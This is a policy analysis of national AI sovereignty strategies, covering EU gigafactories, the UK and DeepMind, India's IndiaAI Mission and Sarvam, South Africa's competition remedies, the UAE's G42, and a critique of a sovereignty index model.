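Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, reached different conclusions in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness. As the AI Now Institute summarizes it, he called for an extra €800 billion a year in public and private investment, and for more uniform regulation across the EU. He treated the lack of large European cloud companies as a sign of a deeper weakness, and wanted a competition policy that would let European firms merge and grow. His plan would have AI developers work with carmakers, manufacturers and telecom companies, and would shield them from antitrust enforcement.

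Draghi and von Thun disagree mainly about company size. Mergers could help if European companies fail because they are too small to pay for research and computing. But if they fail because American firms control access to customers, a merged company would face the same obstacle, and Europeans would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

On capital, the AI Now Institute's own research supports Draghi, finding that Europe has no equivalent of Silicon Valley to fund the expensive later stages of a company's growth. Later official evidence also supports him. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a 2025 US Federal Reserve assessment that most private AI investment goes to the United States. It also cites a June 2026 Commission report that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. Neither problem comes from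 the AI Act, and tougher antitrust enforcement would not fix electricity costs.

The evidence on regulation is thinner. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) quotes the head of a Portuguese-German chamber of commerce, who says bureaucracy is what worries German investors about a planned data center. That complaint is about paperwork in general, so it would remain even if the EU repealed its rules on foundation models.

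### The gigafactories

The data center in Portugal is a candidate for the EU's largest AI project so far, a plan for seven *gigafactories*, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission opened the bidding in July 2026. It wants about €30 billion (about $34 billion) in total, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and the rest from private investors. The total is a tenth of what five American companies put into AI and data centers in 2025. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening them.

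Much of the public money is uncertain. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy group Open Future, explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, while a further €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027. Companies raise the money to build the gigafactories, and the EU and member states promise only to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it.

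The tender documents call this arrangement "de-risking". It protects taxpayers better than a grant would, because they pay nothing if the gigafactory never opens and receive computing time if it does. But they carry the risk that European researchers and startups will not need all of it.

A gigafactory also needs other customers, and the tender allows the largest cloud companies to be among the main ones. Microsoft could rent a large part of a gigafactory and sell services from it that do not have to meet the project's conditions on European control. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must explain how they will find more European ones over time. American companies will also supply the chips, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The project is meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it could bring them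 both chip sales and extra data center space.

Even so, American firms would not necessarily own the data centers. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton. If Microsoft rented space from this group, the group could also rent to Microsoft's competitors. Europe would depend less on American firms than if Microsoft owned the data center, but it would still be far from independent.

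Investors were slow to commit. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the EU moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none. But the news came three weeks before the original deadline, and companies often file large bids at the last moment.

The EU could have built more itself. It already has public supercomputers, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists one of them, JUPITER, among the ten most powerful in the world. Another option is to bargain. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests in *Back to the future* that the EU use its lead in chipmaking machines to secure a steady supply of AI chips. Europe would accept that it depends on American companies and use their dependence on ASML, which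 makes these machines, as leverage.

In the blog post *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Grimm and a colleague argue that protectionism and industrial policy will not fix Europe's problems. Early reports had just indicated that the Trump administration had used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's model Fable, which made their argument harder to defend. They reply that the United States has no more control over AI models than over the other software that Europeans use. That is true, but it could also be a reason to worry about the other software.

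### DeepMind and British computing

Britain let Google buy DeepMind, a leading AI startup in London, for about £400 million in January 2014. Davies (2024) notes in *A Lost Decade?* that the government made no formal statement about the sale, and that DeepMind came up only once in the 2014 parliamentary record, months after the sale. In his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the deal and whether it could still buy the company back.

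Much of the UK's standing in AI research depends on DeepMind. The UK's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2%, but only 1.9% without DeepMind. Any country's share would fall without its best laboratory, but a drop of almost three-quarters is severe. The UK also had just 1.4% of the world's computing capacity, and its rank had fallen from third in 2005 to tenth, behind Italy, Russia and Finland.

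DeepMind said it sold to Google partly to get access to computing power. If the government had blocked the sale and done nothing else, Britain might have kept a company that could not afford its own experiments. Davies doubts that DeepMind was ever really independent, because it had American venture capital backing from early on.

Davies extends this doubt to British policy as a whole. He writes that politicians' talk of an arms race Britain can win offers "a fantasy of independence" while funding and infrastructure still come from Silicon Valley. In her summary for the AI Now Institute, Kak applies the phrase to Britain's plans for a public supercomputer. Davies himself criticizes the public computing plans of 2023 more mildly, as fairly modest by global standards. Kak's point still has some force, since the government was putting close to $1.5 billion into computing when Microsoft pledged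 nearly double that for data centers in the country. But a public supercomputer can be useful without making Britain independent, for example by running a university's climate model.

Davies would rather the government bargain with its assets, above all the health data of the National Health Service (NHS). Until now it has mostly tried to make such data easier for companies to use. It could instead let a company train a diagnostic system on NHS scans only if the health service got the product cheaply or received shares in the company.

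### The AI Security Institute and the 2025 plan

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to build its own expertise on the risks of advanced models. Davies warned that it might become "the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". Developers could get free testing and some credibility, while the government would have no power to make them fix the faults it found. The public also benefits when a developer fixes a dangerous fault. The service would entrench large firms only if it helped them more than their smaller rivals, and Davies offers no evidence on that. The government has since renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, as FGS Global's *Where does the UK go next in the global AI race* mentions, but the new name does not address Davies's criticism about legal powers.

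The Labour government elected in 2024 published its own strategy, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the following January. The plan describes Britain as a medium-sized country with little money to spare, and the government hopes the world's best investors will put capital into British startups and AI infrastructure. Shearer and Davies (2025) respond in *Code Dependency* that this approach "risks reinforcing tech monopolies". They want wider access to AI, independent research and forms of ownership that serve the public.

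Direct public investment cannot have contributed much to this reinforcement. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’*, a one-year review of the plan, found that leading AI firms had raised £20.2 billion, only about 2% of it from the government. Government purchasing may matter more. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from the University of Cambridge's AI program, ai@cam, finds that public services tend to buy from established technology companies, while British AI firms struggle to find the first large customers they need to grow. It adds that competition policy gets lower priority when it seems to threaten foreign investment. Von Thun's plan to combine public support with antitrust enforcement would be hard to carry out in Britain because the government would have to act against some of the companies whose money it is trying to attract.

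## India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates: development, self-reliance and state control

*Sovereign AI* is any AI that a country builds or runs under its own control, though people disagree about what counts as control. When European politicians talk about sovereignty in AI, they mostly mean depending less on American companies. India's government ties sovereign AI to a long campaign for self-reliance, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ties it to state security. South Africa's government talks less about sovereignty than about leading Africa.

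### Self-reliance and computing in India

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's coalition, which has governed India since 2014, believes that the country must depend less on others to be rich and secure. Its slogan is *Atma Nirbhar Bharat*, or "self-reliant India", though self-reliance has guided Indian technology policy since the 1950s. In their chapter for the AI Now Institute, Panday and Samdub quote Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister for information technology. He said India could settle for an AI industry driven by "Google, Meta, Indian startups, and Indian companies", but the government did not think that was enough. Since his list already includes Indian companies, he wanted the state to have a role of its own, which is more than a switch from foreign suppliers to local ones.

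Chips are the hardest part. The government has offered more than $10 billion in incentives and will pay up to half the cost of a new plant. But the plants it wanted would make older types of chips, for phones and cars, and none had opened by early 2024. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, nearly all of them for foreign companies such as Intel and Nvidia.

In 2023 the Indian government launched AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer in Pune for startups and researchers. It wanted to avoid renting computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, though the Indian company that built AIRAWAT used Nvidia's *GPUs*, the chips that train most AI models. AIRAWAT has 656 of them. The machines that Meta and Microsoft use to train their models have more than ten thousand each, but a startup adapting an existing speech model to Marathi, for example, would not need that many. Panday and Samdub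 think AIRAWAT may be too small for large models but is still useful, because it gives Indian startups a discount and computing power was so scarce that some might not find any elsewhere.

The IT ministry also proposed a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, in partnership with private companies. Panday and Samdub expect such a partnership to bring little change in who holds power, and they cite the institute's criticism of the American plan for a National AI Research Resource. India's main program since then, the IndiaAI Mission, also relies on private suppliers. It has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) and subsidizes computing time for approved projects. By August 2026 it had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is equivalent to about 1,060 GPUs running nonstop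 for a year, or an average of four or five per project. Companies that train large models presumably got far more than the average, and most of the others less.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies have won bids to supply chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. This range gives India some bargaining power over prices but no protection if the US government restricts exports, because all five chip companies are American. The winning bidders will probably also sell computing power to firms abroad. That makes sense if the chips would otherwise stand idle, but if they are busy, Indian startups will have to compete for them with richer customers. It is hard to tell which is the case. Singh and Sengupta (2025) complain in *Sovereign AI* that India does not regularly publish how much of its public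 computing capacity researchers use or what an hour costs.

### India Stack

India has had more success with software. *India Stack*, a set of state-built digital platforms, grew out of projects such as the biometric identity system Aadhaar and the payment system UPI. A company that lends small sums to shopkeepers can check a borrower's identity through Aadhaar and send the money through UPI, without building either system. The lender keeps the interest on loans it makes using platforms the state pays for. Kak's summary for the AI Now Institute treats this as a striking example of de-risking.

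Panday and Samdub argue that the private market that develops around such platforms depends on continued government spending. Its products may replace imports within India, but they are unlikely to succeed in countries without the same subsidized platforms. That is a problem for the government's AI strategy, which aims to make India the "AI garage for 40% of the world", meaning the developing countries. But a platform that any lender can use helps newcomers at least as much as large firms, so the subsidy does not obviously entrench anyone. The risks to citizens are a stronger objection. Critics of Aadhaar say that it has shut some of the most vulnerable people out of public services and increased surveillance, and India's 2023 data protection law gives the government and companies broad exemptions.

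It is also unclear how well the approach carries over to AI. Every payment needs roughly the same few pieces of information, but models for crop diseases and court records need entirely different data. The proposed India Datasets Platform would bring together anonymized data from government departments. Chandrasekhar said only Indian startups would have access, which would favor domestic firms. Bhashini, a public program that collects data in Indian languages, is less of a national effort than it looks, because one of its major contributors is a Google project with the Indian Institute of Science.

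### Indian models and the state's stake in them

In early 2024, Panday and Samdub found that Indian companies had built most of their language models on American ones. The startup Sarvam had based its Hindi model on Meta's Llama, and the software company Zoho used ChatGPT. Krutrim, which the ride-hailing company Ola promoted as India's first "full-stack" AI, was reportedly a repackaged OpenAI product. Relying on OpenAI's service leaves a company more exposed than building on Llama. A product that sends each question to OpenAI stops working if OpenAI ends the service, while anyone who has downloaded Llama can keep running it whatever Meta does.

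The finding is now out of date, at least for the leading startup. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India. In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists two by Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a speech model by Gnani.AI and a family of multilingual models called BharatGen.

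In return for the subsidized computing, the government is set to receive 1–2% of Sarvam through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation of Sarvam's latest funding round, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It is too small to give the government much say in the company, but it is more than France seems to have asked of Mistral.

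In November 2026 Sarvam announced that it would also run other developers' models for its customers, including several Chinese ones. Critics asked whether a company with preferential access to GPUs should build a business on foreign technology. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate but blame policy more than Sarvam, because India has picked champions without building an industry around them. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and Sarvam can keep running them on its own terms. It depends on China less than Zoho depended on OpenAI. But Sarvam's subsidy was for training models, and engineers learn less from hosting a finished model than from training one.

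Panday and Samdub also find that India's AI policy hardly addresses the needs of outsourcing firms such as Infosys and Wipro, focusing instead on farming, health care and social inclusion. Outsourcing dominates the country's technology sector and is the part with the most to lose from AI, which could automate much of the back-office work these firms do for foreign clients.

The Indian government quickly changed its position on regulating AI. Chandrasekhar said in April 2023 that India would not regulate it, but two months later he was arguing for rules. In early 2024, after Google's Gemini made controversial statements about Modi, the IT ministry told companies that they needed explicit permission to offer AI models to Indian users. Chandrasekhar said this was meant for large platforms, though the text made no such distinction. Indian models with obvious flaws drew less scrutiny. Panday and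 Samdub see the talk of safety and responsibility as a way for the government to gain control over AI companies. If so, that control restricted Google more than its Indian rivals, rather than entrenching Google's position.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings on AI. A month earlier the AI Now Institute had published *Reframing Impact*, a series about the summit, along with an essay that called for a "people-centered alternative". Panday and Samdub had similarly complained in 2024 that talk of social inclusion lets the state build computing and data systems that mainly benefit private companies.

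### South Africa's plans and its competition authority

South Africa wants to lead Africa in AI, but Makumbirofa, in her chapter for the AI Now Institute, finds no defined measure of success. A presidential commission set up in 2019 judged the country's AI industry "seriously underperforming" and recommended a national AI institute, which opened in 2022 with two universities as partners. The institute's projects include work on mining, farming, biometric checks for visas, and document management in the courts. Makumbirofa could find no detailed reports on their budgets or progress.

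International rankings have filled the gap. South Africa ranked 77th of 193 countries in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI, behind Mauritius (61st) and Egypt (62nd). Makumbirofa warns that such rankings reflect the interests of the people who design them. They also measure the wrong thing for a project like the visa system. The government could judge that project by how long applicants wait and how many it wrongly turns away.

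The commission's plan does not explain how new technology would help with crime, high unemployment, inequality or an unreliable electricity supply. A rural clinic cannot use a diagnostic system during a blackout, so a plan for AI in health care has to account for unreliable power. Skills are another obstacle. In 2022 only 55% of candidates passed the national mathematics exam, which had a pass mark of 30%. In December 2023 President Cyril Ramaphosa promised $53 million for doctoral programs in AI and other advanced fields, but this will do little for pupils who leave school without basic mathematics.

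South Africa has long attached social conditions to business, as the AI Now Institute wants the United States to do. Under its policy of Black economic empowerment, companies need a good rating to get financing and incentives. In 2016, the government raised the minimum share of Black ownership for the technology sector from 25% to 30%. Gaps in the law let companies earn good ratings without really changing who ran them, and critics worry that the benefits have gone mainly to wealthier Black households. Conditions on AI subsidies could fail in the same way if companies can satisfy them on paper.

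Public money also tends to run out before a product reaches the market. Makumbirofa gives the example of a South African desalination technology that Israeli companies adopted and profited from. Foreign firms are building much of the infrastructure, including a $160 million data center by the American company Equinix. She fears these firms will shape the industry around their own priorities, but accepts that the country needs private investment.

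South Africa's most forceful measure came from its Competition Commission, which finished an inquiry into online platforms, including app stores, travel sites and food delivery, in July 2023 and imposed enforceable remedies. Google may no longer favor its own products over smaller South African platforms. Booking.com had to drop its *narrow price parity* clauses, which stop a hotel from charging less on its own website than on Booking.com. Makumbirofa calls these the first remedies in Africa to confront the power of big technology companies. They do not cover AI models, but the rule against self-preference could matter for AI if Google promotes its own assistant in search results. The case is also relevant to the problem, seen in Britain, that a government may hesitate to act against companies whose investment it wants. Google had chosen South Africa for its first African cloud region less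 than a year before the remedies, and it responded to them by partnering with the tourism department to improve online travel listings.

South Africa had no comprehensive AI policy when Makumbirofa wrote, as ministers admitted. The communications department published a framework for one in August 2024. Makumbirofa worries that the delay favors quick innovation over protection from harm. It may also hold back innovation, since she finds that companies hesitate to expand pilot projects when they do not know what rules will apply.

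### The UAE: AI policy as a security regime

In the UAE the same people oversee AI and national security. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, founded in 2018. G42's subsidiaries work in cloud computing, health care and other fields, and one of them runs a civil defense system with the interior ministry. G42 has also faced criticism for its ties to ToTok, a messaging app that the government allegedly used for spying (Al Khatib's chapter misprints the name as TikTok). Al Khatib argues that the overlap between AI and national security is central to the UAE's policy. The government sees leadership in AI as a way to keep the country secure after oil, and it designs its AI industry with surveillance and threat prediction in mind.

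Some of her evidence is about the Emirati state in general. The restrictions on trade unions and the press would exist without AI, but they affect what the AI policy can become. The number of people working in AI or related jobs rose from 30,000 to 120,000 in the two years to September 2023, and many of them are newcomers who cannot organize. In 2022 a newspaper owned by the deputy prime minister's company dismissed most of its staff after reporting on anger over fuel prices, so a journalist who found that an AI system was harming people would have good reason to keep quiet.

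G42 also led the development of Jais, an Arabic language model, with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras. Al Khatib grants that Jais is more than a publicity exercise, because it gives 400 million Arabic speakers access to a kind of tool that mostly serves English speakers. She worries about the training text, which includes material from social networks. The UAE has a record of using automated accounts to spread its views on the coup in Sudan and the war in Yemen, and a model could absorb those views. This is plausible, but she reports no test of what Jais writes about either country.

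She is also skeptical of the claim that Emirati models are open. The license for Falcon 180B, a model from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, did limit openness by barring other companies from selling hosted access to it. But the restriction seems aimed at cloud providers such as Amazon, so it denied business to one of the firms the AI Now Institute most wants to restrain.

The UAE's wealth gives it leverage that India and South Africa lack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought Emirati investment in a chip venture that might have needed up to $7 trillion. American AI companies therefore depend to some extent on Emirati capital, and the UAE depends on American chips.

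Al Khatib describes the United Arab Emirates as playing both sides between the United States and China. In March 2023 G42 bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That December, after American spy agencies had warned about G42's dealings with Chinese companies, its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. In January 2024 a US congressman accused G42 of links to companies that support China's military, though he did not release the documents he cited. G42 replied that it had "aligned commercially with U.S. partners since 2022" and avoided Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with the ByteDance purchase, although the stake was only about 0.05% of ByteDance and would have given G42 no influence there.

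Since then the UAE has moved closer to the United States. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Singh and Sengupta note that the deal came with an agreement between the two governments on security assurances. OpenAI chose the UAE in 2025 for one of its Stargate data center projects abroad, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026). The UAE has also worked with France on AI infrastructure. But it could no longer work with both the United States and China on advanced chips once Washington made G42 choose between them.

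### Sovereignty as a product

Yew and colleagues argue that American companies have turned sovereignty into a product. Nvidia was one of the first to promote the term "sovereign AI", which it defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A data center full of Nvidia chips can meet this definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company is working with more than ten of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together control about two-thirds of the world's cloud market, sell "sovereign" cloud services that keep European data in Europe. US law can still require these companies to hand over data, and they can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit in 2025.

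The paper compares these companies with the Western oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the last century. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern nation. British oil companies trained local workers to be more productive but did not teach them how to run an oil business. When governments later nationalized their oil, they still needed foreign experts. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo software is free to download, but companies that use it in their products need a license, which starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much of what people learn would still be useful with another company's technology.

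They also point to the workers who label data for models in many languages. Scale AI, an American company, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a language of southern India. A model that preserves a language may therefore bring little money to its speakers.

The main limit of the comparison, which the paper acknowledges, is that oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies come to sell one. Another is that an oil concession could bind a country for decades, whereas a chip is out of date within a few years, and the buyer can then switch suppliers if its engineers know how to use another company's chips.

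Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, defend partial control, arguing that no country makes everything AI needs and that even the United States imports minerals for its chips. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data, compute, models and norms (how well AI fits local languages and values) and combine the scores into an index of sovereignty. Each extra rupee spent in one area brings a smaller gain than the last, so a government should divide its spending so that the next rupee would bring the same gain in any of the four. Data and compute also reinforce each other, because the formula for control over models includes a term that multiplies their scores. Chips without usable data therefore add nothing through that term.

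Openness to foreign technology, O, runs from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full openness). Its benefit, g ln(1 + kO), grows more slowly as O rises, while its risk, pO, grows at a constant rate. If α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level is O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it. Singh and Sengupta conclude that the best choice is rarely 0 or 1. The formula alone does not show this, because a low enough risk makes full openness best and a high enough risk makes isolation best. They do not estimate the risk for India or the UAE.

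A bigger problem is that compute raises the index no matter who supplies it. If India spends a billion dollars on Nvidia chips, its sovereignty score goes up. The danger of relying on Nvidia appears only in the separate openness calculation, as if India could choose its exposure after buying the chips. The model's assumptions therefore exclude the objection that Yew and colleagues raise.

Their practical advice is better than the model. They want India to run AI for sensitive public services on servers inside the country, write exit terms into cloud contracts and keep a domestic fallback for critical work. A hospital system that followed this advice could use Microsoft's cloud for research and still read patients' scans if Microsoft withdrew. This kind of sovereignty is modest, but a government can check whether it has it.

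Sarvam's progress supports the case for partial control, since the company learned to train large models even though India's public computing program runs on American chips. After Sarvam raised $300 million in June 2026, its cofounder Vivek Raghavan argued in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) that India must invest in domestic models, computing and talent. He may be right, but Sarvam sells sovereign AI and would be among the first to benefit. A ministry that could not switch away from Sarvam would also have much the same problem as one that could not leave Microsoft.
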